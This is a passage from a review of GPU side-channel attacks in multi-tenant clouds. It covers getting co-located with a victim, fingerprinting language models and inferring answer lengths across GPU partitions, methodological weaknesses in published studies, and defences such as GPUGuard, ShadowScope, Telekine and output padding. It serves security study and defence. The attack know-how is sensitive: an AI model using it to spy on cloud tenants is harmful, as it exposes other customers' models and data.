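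Shao and colleagues studied serverless clouds, where customers upload a function and the provider decides which server runs it. Some schedulers send functions that need the same software package to the same server to avoid loading it again. An attacker who knows which packages the victim uses can request the same ones. Companies such as Airbnb have published lists of the open-source software they use. In a test on Microsoft's Azure Functions, the researchers got functions from different accounts onto the same server.

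*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) reached a similar result for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and described co-location as "surprisingly simple and cheap". Older methods of confirming co-location had stopped working, but contention still revealed it. An attacker on a shared GPU could use contention in the same way. If the victim runs a public service, the attacker can send it requests at chosen moments and check for delays at those moments.

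Both studies looked at ordinary cloud servers, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how hard it is to get onto the same GPU as a specific customer. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) got three accounts onto one GPU at Puzl Cloud, but all three were their own.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how hard it is for an attacker to get onto a victim's GPU. Suppose a provider splits each of 1,000 GPUs into eight parts and assigns customers to them at random. Seven of the other 7,999 parts are on the victim's GPU, so an attacker who rents 20 parts has about a 1.7 percent chance of getting at least one of those seven. Over 40 fresh attempts, the chance rises to about 50 percent. Real schedulers don't place customers at random, which could make the search much easier or harder.

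Attacks on desktop computers don't have this problem, but the attacker has to get the spy program onto the victim's computer. Once the program is running under the victim's account, it can often read the victim's files directly, so the attacker has less need for a side channel. An attacker who spies from a web page doesn't have to install a program.

### What the large clouds split between customers

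Many cloud customers rent whole GPUs. For example, AWS gives a virtual machine direct control of one or more GPUs on most of its G6 machines, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*. These customers don't share their GPUs with other customers, though they may still share the host computer.

The large providers also sell parts of GPUs:

| Product | Smallest share | Who shares the GPU |
|---|---|---|
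| AWS G6f | 1/8 of an L4 | Virtual machines |
| Google fractional G4 | 1/8 of an RTX PRO 6000 | Virtual machines |
| Azure NVads A10 v5 | 1/6 of an A10 | Virtual machines |
| Google Kubernetes Engine | 1/7 with MIG; also time slicing and MPS | Containers in one customer's cluster |
| Amazon EKS, time slicing | No fixed share | Containers in one customer's cluster |

The G6f machines were AWS's first with partitioned GPUs (AWS, *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*, 2025). Google previewed its version in March 2026 (Lohmeyer, *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, 2026). The providers presumably rent the remaining parts of each GPU to other customers, since the product would make little sense otherwise.

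The first three products all use NVIDIA's vGPU software, which can share a chip between customers in more than one way. NVIDIA lists one form in which each virtual machine has its own MIG instance, and another, for GPUs such as the RTX PRO 6000, in which several virtual machines take turns on one instance. The L4 and the A10 don't support MIG, so their customers have to take turns on the whole chip. The RTX PRO 6000 supports at most four instances, according to Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs*, so customers with an eighth of the chip each must also take turns.

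Attacks on virtual machines that take turns using a GPU are therefore the most relevant to these products, especially the TLB attack from February 2026. The victim in that attack had a third of an A10, the GPU model that Microsoft splits. Microsoft Azure's *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5* describes the partitioning as a "strong, hardware-backed security boundary". The attack casts doubt on that description, although the researchers ran it on their own server.

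Attacks between MIG instances matter less in Google Kubernetes Engine, where Google attaches only whole GPUs to a customer's machines and the customer's own containers share the partitions. MIG provides hardware isolation, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, but Google advises against using it for untrusted workloads in its MIG instructions. A company could still run its own customers' code in such a cluster despite that advice, and smaller providers such as Puzl Cloud have rented out single MIG instances. Amazon's equivalent service also offers time slicing, which does not isolate containers' memory or compute, according to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*.

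### When the victim is not on the list

In a closed-world test, every victim is on the list of candidates that the classifier learned. Kim and colleagues and Nazaraliyev and colleagues each tested a list of 20 models this way and reported F1 scores of about 94 percent. But a classifier with 20 labels and no "none of these" option has to give every trace one of the 20 names. If it spread unfamiliar models evenly across its labels, each label would wrongly get 5 percent of them.

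Suppose an attacker is looking for one particular model, which 1 percent of neighbours run. The classifier detects it 94 percent of the time and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of the other neighbours. Among 10,000 neighbours, 100 run the model, and the classifier finds 94 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 94 of the 589 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct.

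The general formula is:

share of correct alarms = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of neighbours that run the model.

Measuring the same neighbour twice would help if the errors were independent. Two alarms in a row would then be correct about 78 percent of the time. But if a neighbour's model closely resembles the target, the classifier will probably make the same mistake every time.

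If the attacker already knows there is a 50 percent chance that a certain company uses the model, an alarm from the same classifier is correct about 95 percent of the time. Fingerprinting is therefore much better for confirming a suspicion about a known victim than for finding unknown ones.

Ferguson and colleagues partly avoided the closed-world problem in their website attack by giving the classifier a label for unlisted sites. The same approach could work for models, although new ones appear all the time. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its layers, so the classifier would probably identify a fine-tuned model as the original. That would help an attacker, but it wouldn't reveal what the company changed.

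### Busy services and software updates

A classifier also works less well when the victim runs under different conditions from those in the training data. Language model services often batch several requests together, which changes how long kernels run and sometimes which kernels the software uses. New requests may also join a batch while others are still running, so there may be no pause to show where one answer ends. The most precise length attack between MIG instances needed a victim that handled one request at a time.

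The attacks are harder when several neighbours are active. In the worst case that Kim and colleagues tested, changing the number of background programs cut the F1 score to about 50 percent. An attacker could train on mixtures of programs, but the number of mixtures grows quickly. Three neighbours that each run one of 20 models can form 1,540 combinations, so at 100 recordings per combination the attacker would need 154,000 recordings, compared with 2,000 for a single neighbour. Even a correct result wouldn't reveal which neighbour was running which model.

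Updates to drivers and other software can change the timing of each step. The leak may survive an update even if the trained classifier no longer works well. The memory-barrier leak on the H100 was present with every driver the researchers tried. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues' classifier was only 72 percent accurate on another provider's machine with a different driver and CUDA version. Because the machine and the software both changed, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the driver. An attacker who can rent the same kind of machine can retrain the classifier, but has to do so after each important update.

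### What a review of 83 papers found

*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers tested new side and covert channels in 83 papers, published between 2014 and 2024 at eight leading security and computer-architecture conferences. The review looked for 19 kinds of flaw. One researcher assessed each paper, a second checked the assessment, and they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The average paper still had 5.72 full or partial flaws.

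The table shows the flaws that bear most on real-world use. Each percentage covers only the papers to which the criterion applied.

| Flaw | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair comparison with earlier attacks | 67.3% | 3.8% |
| Code or materials missing | 49.4% | 24.1% |
| No measurement of how noise affects the attack | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Tests on only one platform | 20.7% | 0% |
| Tests only in highly controlled or simplified conditions | 16.9% | 0% |
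| Software version of the target missing | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Details of the classifier missing | 8.0% | 44.0% |

These rates may not apply to GPU research. Of the 83 papers, 73 tested CPUs, nine tested discrete GPUs and three tested integrated ones. Fayolle and colleagues don't give separate rates for GPUs. Their sample includes several of the main GPU papers, such as *Rendered Insecure* and *Spy in the GPU-box*, but ends before the attacks on the H100 and Grace Hopper.

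GPU studies have some of the same problems. For example, Dutta and colleagues ran their attacks between GPUs with no other programs on the server. Others did better, such as Kim and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy they lost when background programs were running. Fayolle and colleagues single out two papers for openly admitting that their comparisons with earlier work were unfair, and both are about GPUs (one by Ahn and colleagues, the other by Dutta and colleagues).

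The flaws listed in this review are cases of missing or misleading evidence, and they don't prove that an attack would fail elsewhere. The review also has no separate category for closed-world tests or base rates, so a paper could avoid all 19 flaws even if it tested its classifier only on models from its own list.

### What the attacks have recovered

The table compares side channels on an undivided GPU, between MIG instances, and between GPUs in one server. "None found" means that no published demonstration seems to exist.

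| What the spy learns | One undivided GPU | Separate MIG instances | Separate GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which of 200 websites, about 92% accuracy (Kim and colleagues) | Which of 25 GPU programs, F1 93.6% (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Which of 18 applications, F1 up to 97.78% (*NVBleed*) |
| Model identity | Which of 20 image classifiers, F1 94.4% (Kim and colleagues) | Which of 20 language models, F1 93.7% (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Only as part of the same 18 applications (*NVBleed*) |
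| Layer structure | Layers of three networks, with an old driver (Wei and colleagues) | None found | Only an effect of one layer's size on cache misses (Dutta and colleagues) |
| Prompt or output length | None found as a separate test | Exact answer length in 97.4% of cases (memory-barrier attack) | Correlation of up to 0.99 with answer length (Song and colleagues) |
| Words in the answer | 82.5% of tokens, with access to the victim's copy of the model (Ding and colleagues) | None found | None found |
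| Weights | None found | None found | None found |

These results come from very different tests, so comparing the figures doesn't show which attacks work better. For instance, the correlation of 0.99 excludes the roughly one in three new victim processes on which the attack failed.

The empty bottom row fits what is known about GPU timing, since weight values hardly affect how long an ordinary layer takes to run. A covert channel could carry weights out, but the sender would already need access to them.

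The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, another way an attacker can get at weights. It uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to corrupt the tables that record where the GPU stores data. The attacker can then read or change anything in the GPU's memory, which makes GPUBreach far more serious than a timing leak.

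### Do coarse leaks matter?

Most of these leaks arguably do little harm. Many companies disclose which model they use, and knowing that an answer had 80 tokens rarely reveals what it said. An attacker who wants private data may find it easier to steal a password or exploit a software bug than to rent GPUs and train classifiers.

Still, an answer's length can reveal information when the attacker knows the possible requests. Song and colleagues suggest matching lengths to known prompt templates. If a medical service produced either a one-line "no problem found" or a full page of advice, an attacker could learn the result from the length alone.

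Coarse leaks can also help with other attacks. Before spying on a victim in a cloud, an attacker has to confirm that the victim is on the same machine, and a fingerprint can do this. The attacker could then use a more damaging method, such as GPUBreach, on that victim rather than on random neighbours. This combination is plausible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it.

For most customers, then, the coarse leaks are a minor risk on their own. They matter more to customers an attacker has already targeted, or whose usage patterns are themselves secret.

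### Use outside research

There seem to be no public reports of criminals or spies using these GPU side channels against real victims. Google found no sign of anyone using Pixnapping, and Santos-Grueiro found no cache attack on a popular website.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A timing loop reads none of the victim's data and looks much like an ordinary GPU program, so an operator would probably have no record of an attack unless it noticeably slowed the victim down.

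## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Because an attack may leave no record, operators have to choose defences without knowing whether anyone is spying on their customers. They can stop tenants from sharing hardware, divide it more completely between them, look for attacks, disguise the victim's work, or limit what a spy can measure.

### A whole GPU for each tenant

Exclusive allocation removes every leak that requires two tenants to use the same chip, including undiscovered ones. Its cost depends on how heavily each tenant uses its GPU.

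Suppose four customers each need a GPU 20 percent of the time, and a GPU costs $3 an hour. An hour of useful work costs $15 if each customer has a separate GPU, but $3.75 if they share one and keep it busy 80 percent of the time. Sharing also causes conflicts. If the customers need the GPU at random times, at least two will want it at once about 18 percent of the time. A customer who keeps a GPU busy 90 percent of the time pays only $3.33 per useful hour, so exclusive use costs that customer very little extra.

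Tenants with separate GPUs may still have channels outside the chip, because they can share NVLink, a PCIe switch or a host memory controller, and containers on the same host share a driver. Renting the whole server removes these channels too. Neither a separate GPU nor a whole server stops a covert channel between two programs that belong to the same tenant, such as a malicious library and an accomplice.

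### Dividing everything that tenants share

MIG keeps tenants from pushing each other's data out of the L2 cache, but researchers have found leaks through parts that it leaves shared, including some far from the caches, such as the PCIe link that Miao and colleagues used. The table lists what a more complete partition would have to cover. Nobody seems to have published tests of these possible designs on real GPUs.

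| Shared part | How to divide it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Third-level TLB and its overflow buffers | Reserve entries for each instance | Small, since most programs rarely need this level |
| Grace Hopper's access counters | Give each instance one set of 32 | Each instance could track 64 MB at a time instead of sharing 512 MB |
| Memory barriers | Apply them only to the issuing tenant's part of the L2 cache | New hardware |
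| Driver queues and locks | Give each tenant a separate queue and a fixed share of the driver's time | Slower page moves and launches |
| PCIe link | Reserve bandwidth for each instance | Slower copies |

A reserved share must stay reserved even when its owner is idle. Suppose two tenants each have half of a link that carries 20 GB per second. If the system lends out unused bandwidth, a tenant whose copies run at 20 GB per second can tell that the neighbour is idle. With strict halves, the copies always run at 10 GB per second, so the tenant learns nothing from their speed, but half the link goes unused whenever one tenant is idle.

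### Detecting an attack

A detector lets programs share the hardware freely until it detects suspicious behaviour. *GPUGuard* (2019) uses a decision tree, a series of simple tests on measurements, to detect contention between kernels that run side by side, and then separates those kernels. According to *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Riverside, it separates them at different levels of the hardware, so that programs can keep sharing wherever that is safe.

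In tests, *GPUGuard* detected all contention, with a false positive rate of 8.5 percent. Programs ran 8 to 23 percent slower while the separation was active and at full speed otherwise. If false alarms affected 8.5 percent of ordinary running time, the average slowdown would be between 0.7 and 2 percent. Even with the separation active, programs ran 69 to 96 percent faster than if they had taken turns on the hardware.

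*GPUGuard*'s perfect detection rate applies only to attacks that cause contention. Kim and colleagues point out that a spy running an empty timing loop causes hardly any. *GPUGuard* also appeared a year before MIG and deals with kernels that may share an SM, which MIG prevents between instances. There is no evidence that *GPUGuard* could detect a spy in another instance.

Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, monitored the victim's own kernels instead:

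1. They ran each trusted kernel in a safe setting and recorded its performance counters, such as the number of instructions and memory reads.
2. They added a small marker function before and after each kernel. The markers use atomic operations that ordinary kernels rarely need, so they stand out in the counter readings.
3. They compared later runs with the recordings and raised an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

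| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code inside a kernel | V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down the victim's memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

These attacks all tamper with the victim or disturb it. Almusaddar and colleagues did not test a side-channel spy, which can leave the victim's instructions and data unchanged. Their profiler reads counters only for programs in its own GPU context, so it can't directly monitor an attacker in another MIG instance. It might detect a slowdown in the victim, but the comparison is designed to tolerate delays.

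Very short kernels cause more false alarms because the profiler can't take enough readings. The false-alarm rate for one sorting program was 25 percent. The method also needs access to performance counters, which operators restrict because of the 2018 attacks. To avoid both problems, Almusaddar and colleagues designed a version that checks kernels inside the GPU. In a simulation of an older GPU with 15 SMs, this version slowed programs by 4.6 percent on average.

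### Hiding the victim's pattern

A victim can also make its activity look the same whatever it is doing. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this to defend against the cloud provider's own software, which can time a customer's kernels even when the data is encrypted.

Kernel times can reveal information about a model's input. When ResNet-50 classified images on an AMD GPU, its kernel times could be used to tell two kinds of image apart with 78 percent accuracy. With four kinds, accuracy was 42 percent for single images but 65 percent for batches of 32 images of the same kind, so batching can strengthen a leak. The researchers suspect that multiplications by zero affect the timing. In early tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs.

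Telekine runs the application on the customer's computer and sends its commands to a GPU in the cloud. It separates kernel launches from data copies, then pads or splits the commands so that all commands of the same type are the same size. It sends them at a fixed rate and fills gaps with dummy commands. For image models, it sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. The provider could then measure only the total running time, and using that to identify images worked little better than guessing.

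Training three image models took 10 to 22 percent longer. For ResNet-50, the slowdown was 19 percent. The fixed schedule accounted for about 4 percentage points of that, and the rest came from encryption and from running the application far from the GPU. Classifying a single image took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, but with batches of 256 images the slowdown was 21 percent.

Telekine doesn't protect against neighbours. Hunt and colleagues assume that the GPU has no side channels between tenants, and suggest running only one tenant at a time to make sure. A fixed launch rate might still help against the memory-barrier attack on the H100, which measures how often a victim launches kernels. But in Telekine, the GPU discards dummy launches without running them. To mislead a neighbour, the victim would probably have to run empty kernels on the GPU, which nobody seems to have tested.

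Another untested defence is kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one launch. Programmers already use it to make models faster. If software fused every four of GPT-Neo's 19,000 launches into one, an attacker would have only 4,750 to observe. But an attacker who knew which software the victim used could record the fused launches and train a classifier on them.

A language model could hide the length of its answers by padding them to set lengths, such as multiples of 64 tokens. Answers of 65 to 128 tokens would then all take equally long to generate. An 80-token answer would need 48 extra tokens, or 60 percent more decoding work. The model would have to generate these tokens at its normal pace, because adding blank text at the end wouldn't change the GPU's activity. This defence seems to be untested against GPU attacks.

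### Random noise and fixed schedules

Adding random delays is simpler than following a fixed schedule, but a spy can average them out over many measurements. Suppose a kernel takes either 1.0 or 1.2 milliseconds, depending on a secret, and the system adds a random delay with a mean of 2 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. From a single measurement, the spy would guess the secret correctly only about 54 percent of the time.

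If the kernel runs repeatedly with the same secret, the spy can average the measurements. When the delays are independent, the uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of their number:

uncertainty of the average = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of one measurement and n is the number of measurements. After 100 measurements, the uncertainty is 0.1 milliseconds and the spy is right about 84 percent of the time. After 400, which take a little over a second, the spy is right about 98 percent of the time. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of measurements the spy needs, but it would also double the victim's average delay.

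If the system instead made every run last exactly 1.5 milliseconds, both secrets would produce the same average even after a million runs. In this example, the fixed schedule is also much faster than the random delays. But each slot has to be long enough for the slowest run, since a kernel that overran would reveal that it had taken longer. The schedule hides only timing, so a spy could still measure how much cache or memory the kernel used during its slot.

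Noise is more useful when a secret affects only one event, such as the length of a single answer, because the spy can't repeat the measurement.

Kim and colleagues proposed giving workloads equal turns on the GPU, which would be a fixed schedule for time slicing. They suggest that NVIDIA's sharing plugin for Kubernetes could provide these turns, but this is untested. The GPU would also have to stay idle for the rest of any turn that a workload didn't fully use, and the GPU in *Berth* didn't do this.

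### Restricting clocks and counters

Restricting performance counters stops only the attacks that need them, since a spy can often detect the same contention by timing its own work.

Keeping clocks from attackers is harder. If an operator blocked CUDA's event timers, a program could still time its kernels with the CPU's clock, although less precisely. Scripts in web pages have used counting threads as clocks, and the Invalidate+Compare attack doesn't need a clock.

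Still, a replacement clock may not suit every attack. A counting thread stops during other programs' turns, so it can't measure how long those turns last. This is one reason Kim and colleagues believe their attack would not work in practice from a web page. Another is that the browser's compiler would probably remove the empty loop.

### The defences compared

The tests used different hardware and attacks, so the defences' costs are not directly comparable. "Untested" means that there seems to be no published test of the defence against that leak.

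| Channel | Defence | Tested effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Administrator-only access | Blocks ordinary programs from reading them | Developers need permission to tune programs |
| Free-memory query | Report memory in 8 MB steps | Precision for 50 websites fell to about 7% | Less exact memory figures |
| Contention between kernels on one GPU | *GPUGuard* | Detected all contention, with 8.5% false positives | 8–23% slowdown while active |
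| Length of turns | Separate MIG instances | Timing loop detected no sign of the victim on an A100 | Idle capacity in each instance |
| Length of turns | Turns of equal length | Untested | Idle GPU time |
| TLB shared by MIG instances | Flood the buffers when activity looks suspicious | Disrupted the covert channel | One spare instance |
| Memory barriers across MIG instances | Fixed launch rate | Untested | Extra kernel launches |
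| Access counters and driver delays on Grace Hopper | Separate counters and driver queues | Untested | New hardware for the counters; slower page moves |
| Kernel timing visible to the cloud provider | Telekine | Left only the total running time, little better than guessing | 10–22% for training; up to 13.7 times longer for a single image |
| NVLink | Partitions in the switch | Untested | Setup work for the operator |
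| Host memory controller | Separate controllers | Added delay fell from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds | Few tenant groups per server; effect on speed unknown |
| Size of a victim's host-memory footprint | Footprint flattening with 256 MB | Balanced accuracy fell from 96% to 47% | Extra memory traffic |
| Length of a model's answer | Padded output | Untested | Extra tokens |
| GPU cache attacks from web pages | Permission prompt | Untested | An extra decision for users |
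| Compression of private images | Leave sensitive images uncompressed | Untested | More memory traffic |
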